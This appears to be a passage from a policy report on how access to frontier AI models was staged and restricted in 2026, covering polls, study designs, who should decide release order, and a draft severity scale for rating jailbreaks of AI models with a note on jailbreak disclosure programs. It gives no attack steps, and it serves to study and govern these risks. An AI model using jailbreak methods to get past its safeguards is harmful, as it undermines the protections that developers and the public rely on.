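The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* offers a way to judge whether such measures have become ordinary. It treats restrictions on release as extraordinary partly because they bypass normal governance and burden companies and users who have done nothing wrong. They are also harder to justify when a less restrictive measure, such as strengthening society's defenses, could deal with the risk. By this standard, an unpublished review is still extraordinary after its tenth use, because repetition doesn't make it more accountable, even if people stop noticing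 it.

Restricted release by companies has more clearly become routine. In April, Anthropic published a system card for Mythos Preview without putting the model on general sale, the first time it had done so. By November, it was presenting Mythos 5.2 with a list of frequently asked questions, much as it would any other product.

Gallup had already found strong support for safety rules in 2025, so it would be wrong to conclude that the events of 2026 taught the public to accept official control. In May 2026, ARI's *National Tracking Poll #2605066* (2026), which an advocacy group commissioned, found similar support among Republican voters for delaying dangerous releases.

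| Poll | When | Who answered | What they supported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | 2025 | US adults | Keeping safety and data security rules even if AI develops more slowly | 80% |
| ARI | May 2026 | 750 Republican voters | Letting the government delay a system that experts judge a serious threat | 81% |
| Verasight | June 2026 | 1,690 US adults | Letting the government block a system found to pose a risk | 80% |

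The questions differ too much to show a trend, and the last two ask people to assume that the system is dangerous, which makes it easy to agree. But support was already high before the government stopped anything. That support does not extend to secrecy. In the Verasight poll, 89 percent wanted companies to publish safety test results for their most powerful systems, and the same share wanted independent review before deployment, neither of which the White House's unpublished framework provides.

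### How to test the effect of the order

None of these surveys or experiments isolates the effect of release order. For instance, the second Annenberg survey began after Mythos Preview and after Fable 5's launch and suspension, so nobody can separate the effects of these events. By chance, the researchers surveyed half the sample while Fable 5 was offline and the other half after it returned. Comparing the halves might reveal a reaction to its return, but only if opinion moved by about 7 points or more, and it wouldn't test the effect of release order.

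A better study would randomly divide people into three groups and give them news over several months about the same invented series of models. One group would read that partners got each model two months before the public, another that everyone got it immediately, and the third that everyone waited two months. The models' capabilities, safeguards and number of warnings would be the same for all three groups. The researchers would need about 1,570 people in each group, or roughly 4,700 in all, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 5-point difference between two groups when opinion is evenly split.

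Researchers should ask about more than worry, because normalization concerns what people no longer think to question. They could have participants list, without prompting, what they would want to know before the next release. A factual quiz would help separate adaptive from erosive habituation. If people in the first group asked fewer questions, they would have adapted if they also knew more about the safeguards, but the order would have made them complacent if they knew no more than anyone else.

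Invented news can't reproduce months of real coverage, so real releases would be a useful check. Anthropic surveyed 51,993 Americans in November and December 2025, an unusually large baseline from before Mythos Preview. It plans to repeat the survey regularly and to survey other countries. If it released a model in similar countries on different, randomly chosen dates, it could compare opinion between them, although people in the countries that had to wait would still read about the model online.

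## Who should set the order, and by what rules

In 2026, developers and the US government decided between them who got each new model first, and they published little about how they did so. An independent body could make these decisions instead, or each model could be released to everyone on the same day.

### The developer or the government

A developer knows its model better than anyone else and can act within hours. It also hosts the model, so nobody else can enforce an order of access without its help. But it sells to some applicants and competes with others, and outsiders can't tell whether it turned a company down for poor security or for being a rival. OpenAI seems to accept part of this objection. Just Security quotes an OpenAI executive on evaluations of advanced models: "We don't think any specific lab should be making that decision unilaterally."

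A developer could reply that it only needs an auditor to check its choices against published criteria. An audit would help prevent favoritism, but it would do less for people who aren't customers, such as the residents of a town whose water company gets the model last, because they would have no say in the criteria.

The executive branch can use intelligence about foreign hackers that it couldn't share with a company, and compare models from every developer. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (Tech Policy Press), even De Mooy (2026), a critic of the current US process, considers security review before release reasonable in principle. For decades, governments have reviewed technologies that have both civilian and military uses.

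The main objection is that officials could use this power to help their friends. The Center for American Progress imagines the government secretly making the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election, but not the Democratic National Committee. It also imagines the president holding back one company's model while letting through one from a competitor in which his family has invested. There is no public evidence that either has happened, but outsiders would struggle to detect either.

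A defender of executive control could answer that an emergency may leave no time for anyone else to decide. The center partly agrees, saying Congress may need to give the president a clear power to restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. The disagreement is mostly about the limits on that power, which would have to take effect quickly, since Fable 5 was offline for 19 days and an ordinary lawsuit takes much longer.

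### An independent body

An independent body that neither sells models nor answers to a president could set the order. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* recommends this option because developers lack independent verification and regulators' legal thresholds are slow and coarse. Under its proposal, national AI safety institutes would run access within each country, and an international body would publish the criteria, much as the Internet Engineering Task Force publishes the rules computers use to communicate online.

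The proposal has three tiers. Anyone could download deliberately limited models for learning. Researchers and businesses would get stronger models, with more identity checks as capability rises. Only vetted organizations could use frontier models, under full logging. Each system gets a level from 1 to 3 for its capability, its autonomy, the consequences of failure in its field, and its purpose and safety record. The highest of the four sets the tier:

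tier = max(capability, autonomy, consequences, purpose and safety)

This rule is cautious but crude. It could put a weak model built to schedule aircraft maintenance in the top tier because aviation is a high-consequence field. Nobody could then publish the model's weights, even if stronger general-purpose models were free to download.

The paper concedes that the science of evaluation is young, that restrictions concentrate power, that weights leak, and that regulators would have to coordinate across borders. It also doesn't test its scheme on real applicants. The scheme's mathematics requires only that access narrow as risk rises, so two regulators could both follow it and still disagree about every model. The scheme doesn't rank applicants within a tier, which a developer with too few places must do.

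The nearest thing to such a body so far is an industry project. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are exploring a self-regulatory body modeled on the one that oversees US brokers, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the talks began before Anthropic's Dario Amodei publicly called for coordinated testing and auditing.

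The worry is that three large companies would write rules for themselves and their smaller rivals. The brokers' body answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency that reviews its rules. An AI body with similar supervision could be reasonably independent. An international body would also give allies a say, but it couldn't have overridden the June export order unless the United States had agreed to be bound by its decisions.

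### Everyone at once

If everyone gets a model on the same day, companies can't lobby for a place on an early-access list. But attackers also get the model as soon as defenders do, which is a serious problem if it finds software flaws and much less of one if it writes better emails. Simultaneous release therefore makes sense as the default, with exceptions for models that someone can show to be dangerous.

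Even then, people won't benefit equally. For *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026), Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues interviewed and surveyed people from governments, the United Nations, companies, universities and civil society. Participants saw openness as a matter of degree that depends on what a developer publishes and when, as in a staged release. Those in places less prepared for AI put relatively more weight on free access, local languages and training. The researchers conclude that openness can reproduce dependency where people lack computing power and the skills to evaluate a model.

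This is thin evidence about who should get access first. The survey had 37 respondents, and even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 16 percentage points. The researchers also chose their interviewees deliberately. The questions were about digital public goods (open software, data and AI that serve development goals), not restricted frontier models. Still, the study gives some reason to doubt that giving everyone the same release date is enough.

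Dividing the decision among several parties looks better than leaving it to any one of them. A public body could write the criteria, developers could apply them to applicants, and the government could keep a short emergency power to stop a release.

### The rules critics ask for

Most published demands concern the US government's review under Executive Order 14409, but many would suit a developer's partner program too.

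| Rule | Who raises it | What was missing in summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Public criteria for which models need review | De Mooy | The types of capability that trigger a review |
| Public criteria for early access | De Mooy; Just Security criticizes their absence | A definition of "trusted partner" |
| A time limit on the review | De Mooy | When the 30 days start and what happens when they end |
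| A time limit on partners' privileged access | Just Security criticizes its absence | Any end date |
| Written reasons | De Mooy; Center for American Progress asks for mandatory disclosure | A public explanation of the June order |
| Appeal | De Mooy, to another authority; Center for American Progress, to the courts | A defined way to challenge a decision |
| Fair treatment of smaller firms | De Mooy and Just Security | A role for them in writing the rules |
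| Clear terms for allies | Conner, writing in Lawfare, raises the question | Whether developers may share models with foreign governments |

De Mooy wants the developer to be free to release when the review period ends, unless the government invokes a specific legal power and states its basis. This rightly requires the government to justify any delay, but the period should start only once officials have everything they need. Otherwise, a developer that takes 20 days to hand over a working version leaves them only 10 of their 30 days to test it. Even a strict limit on the review wouldn't stop a small group of partners from keeping the model to themselves for a year afterward, which is the concern raised in Just Security.

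De Mooy would also limit the government to five outcomes: release, release with conditions, limited deployment, a short delay for more evidence, or restriction under a named law. Each would need a written rationale that the developer could challenge. She writes that companies already have such rights in other fields, including export controls. This somewhat overstates their rights under export law, because the 2018 statute exempts most decisions made under it from ordinary court review. Congress would therefore probably have to change the law to meet the center's demand for access to the courts.

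De Mooy asks for the criteria for choosing partners, but not the partners' names. The center's election example shows why the names matter, since officials could apply neutral-sounding criteria in a partisan way. But intruders could use a public list to learn which companies have the model. One compromise would be to give the names immediately to members of Congress from both parties and publish them 90 days later.

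Rules are harder to write for smaller firms and allies. De Mooy says that researchers, smaller firms and civil society groups will never have the standing to negotiate for a place. Just Security adds that the order has agencies design the framework "with AI developers" and mentions no one else. The government can't give every small firm a place, but it could give all applicants the same form and deadline. The center says only that the secret framework does not reassure allies. The government could at least say in advance whether an ally's testing institute can be a trusted partner.

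De Mooy wants the government to report each year how many models it reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided. Under her proposal, if officials repeatedly failed to report, the review process would expire unless Congress renewed it. She notes that within days of the order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments.

### What can stay classified

The test questions should stay secret so that nobody can tailor a model to them, but the government could still publish what triggers a review. De Mooy points out that the government has long published thresholds for export rules, such as encryption key length, while keeping its assessment methods classified. She proposes a public screen that developers can use to learn whether to expect a review, followed by a classified test.

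The amount of computing used to train a model is the easiest screen to apply because a developer knows it before training. A pending bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, sets the threshold at 10²⁶ calculations, and the EU's AI Act sets it at 10²⁵. But a developer can make a model much more dangerous after its main training with relatively little extra computing, so the screen should also cover capabilities and later changes.

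Anyone can measure the length of an encryption key, but a model's hacking ability depends on the tools and prompts that testers give it. A public screen for AI will therefore make more mistakes than one for encryption, and it should flag too many models rather than too few. If it flagged 12 models and the classified test confirmed 3, the developers of the other 9 would lose some time, but none of the 12 developers would be surprised by a review.

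### What the developers propose

When the government lifted the controls on Fable 5, Anthropic called for "a durable, transparent process". It wants the rules written into regulation and applied equally to all frontier developers. Until then, it promised to work with the government and other companies on a voluntary standard for security and evaluation. OpenAI wants consistent transparency rules, public institutions that can test models before release, and help for defenders before strong hacking tools become widely available.

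Both companies would benefit from such rules, because predictable rules would make another sudden shutdown less likely and large companies can afford to comply. A compliance bill of $5 million a year is 0.05 percent of revenue for a company with $10 billion in sales and 10 percent for one with $50 million. This is a reason to scale the paperwork to the risk of the model, not to reject the proposals. Anthropic also doesn't say in its post who should choose the early partners.

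### A shared scale for jailbreaks

Soon after restoring Fable 5, Anthropic published a first draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it was developing with its partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

A reviewer scores the jailbreak on each of the draft's four criteria: added capability, breadth, ease of use and ease of discovery. The total gives a minimum level, which reviewers can raise but not lower. If the jailbreak adds no capability beyond existing tools, the scoring stops at CJS-0. Going by Anthropic's account, the Amazon bypass would probably be rated CJS-0.

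A jailbreak's severity rating depends on the date. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak would have been serious if it had got a model to find Log4Shell before anyone else could. The same jailbreak would be rated CJS-0 today because every scanner detects the flaw.

Judging a model by the risk it adds beyond other models makes sense, but it could let developers excuse one another. Suppose two companies release equally capable models with equally weak safeguards. Each could say that a jailbreak of its own model adds no risk because attackers could jailbreak the other company's instead. To prevent this, reviewers should count only what other models do without a jailbreak.

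Adding the scores can also hide a serious problem. A secret technique that produces expert-level attacks on one target might score 4 + 0 + 1 + 0, the same total as a mild but better-known technique that scores 1 + 1 + 1 + 2. Reviewers could raise the level of the more dangerous technique, but the draft doesn't specify who would decide. If the developer decides, a government may not trust the result.

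The proposal has since spread beyond Anthropic's partners. Ferreira (2026) reported on November 10, in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, had proposed a rating system modeled on CVSS, the standard scoring system for software flaws. It grades jailbreaks on capability gains, scope and ease of use, which closely matches Anthropic's draft. No government seems to have adopted it yet. The system would be most useful if officials also said in advance which level would justify restricting a model.

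A scale also needs people to report jailbreaks. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* praises Anthropic's new reporting program for Fable 5 because researchers don't have to sign a nondisclosure agreement and may tell other affected companies. But the program doesn't pay researchers and covers only hacking. Most developers exclude jailbreaks from their reporting programs.

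### Thirty places for 300 applicants

Suppose a developer has a model that is very good at finding software flaws and has 30 places for its first users. The developer receives 300 applications from 12 countries: 120 from its own country, 100 from four close allies and 80 from seven other countries. The numbers here and below are invented.

| Applicants | Number | People who rely on each | Serious flaws its own team would miss |
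|---|---|---|---|
| Software companies | 30 | 100 million | 10% |
| Open-source projects | 50 | 20 million | 60% |
| Banks and phone companies | 70 | 5 million | 30% |
| Hospitals and water utilities | 150 | 200,000 | 80% |

The developer could choose the applicants that protect the most people, or those with the greatest need, meaning those that would miss the most flaws. It could also reserve six places for its own country and six for each of the four allies, and fill each country's places with the applicants that protect the most people. Or it could hold a lottery. It breaks any ties by drawing lots. Each ally's applicants include one software company and five open-source projects.

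| Rule | Software companies | Open-source projects | Banks and phone companies | Hospitals and utilities | People protected per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People to protect | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 300 million |
| Need | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 4.8 million |
| Alliance | 10 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 340 million |
| Lottery, on average | 3 | 5 | 7 | 15 | 103 million |

Each figure in the last column is the number of people who rely on an applicant times the share of flaws its team would miss, summed across the 30 places. This assumes that everyone can fix what the model finds, and it counts people more than once if they rely on several applicants.

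Choosing applicants by how many people they have to protect and choosing them by need produce lists with no applicant in common. The alliance rule does best on this measure, but only by luck. The allies have few software companies, so most of their places go to open-source projects, where the model helps more. The rule also excludes all 80 applicants from the other seven countries, while the lottery would admit about 8 of them. Choosing 30 open-source projects directly would protect 360 million people. Hospitals would be a better choice only if an attack on a hospital did 75 times as much harm per person as an attack on an open-source project.

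Suppose the developer publishes this measure as its criterion. The 50 open-source projects tie for the 30 places, so the developer draws lots among them. It sends everyone else their score with written reasons. One bank sees that the developer counted 5 million people, but the bank's software also runs payments for smaller banks, which brings the total to 60 million. The bank appeals, its score rises from 1.5 million to 18 million, and it gets a place. Without the written reasons, it wouldn't have known about the mistake.

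A limit on waiting time matters too. If the developer admits another 30 applicants every 30 days, the last group waits 270 days. Anthropic expected many rivals to match Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, so attackers might have an equally good model before the last group gets access. Admitting 60 at a time would cut the longest wait to 120 days, which would probably help those applicants more than any improvement in the ranking.

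The draw among the open-source projects would also let researchers estimate the effect of delayed access. Because chance decides which projects wait, researchers could compare how many flaws each group fixes. With only 50 projects, they could detect only a large difference, but the comparison would directly test the order of access, which the Glasswing data couldn't do.
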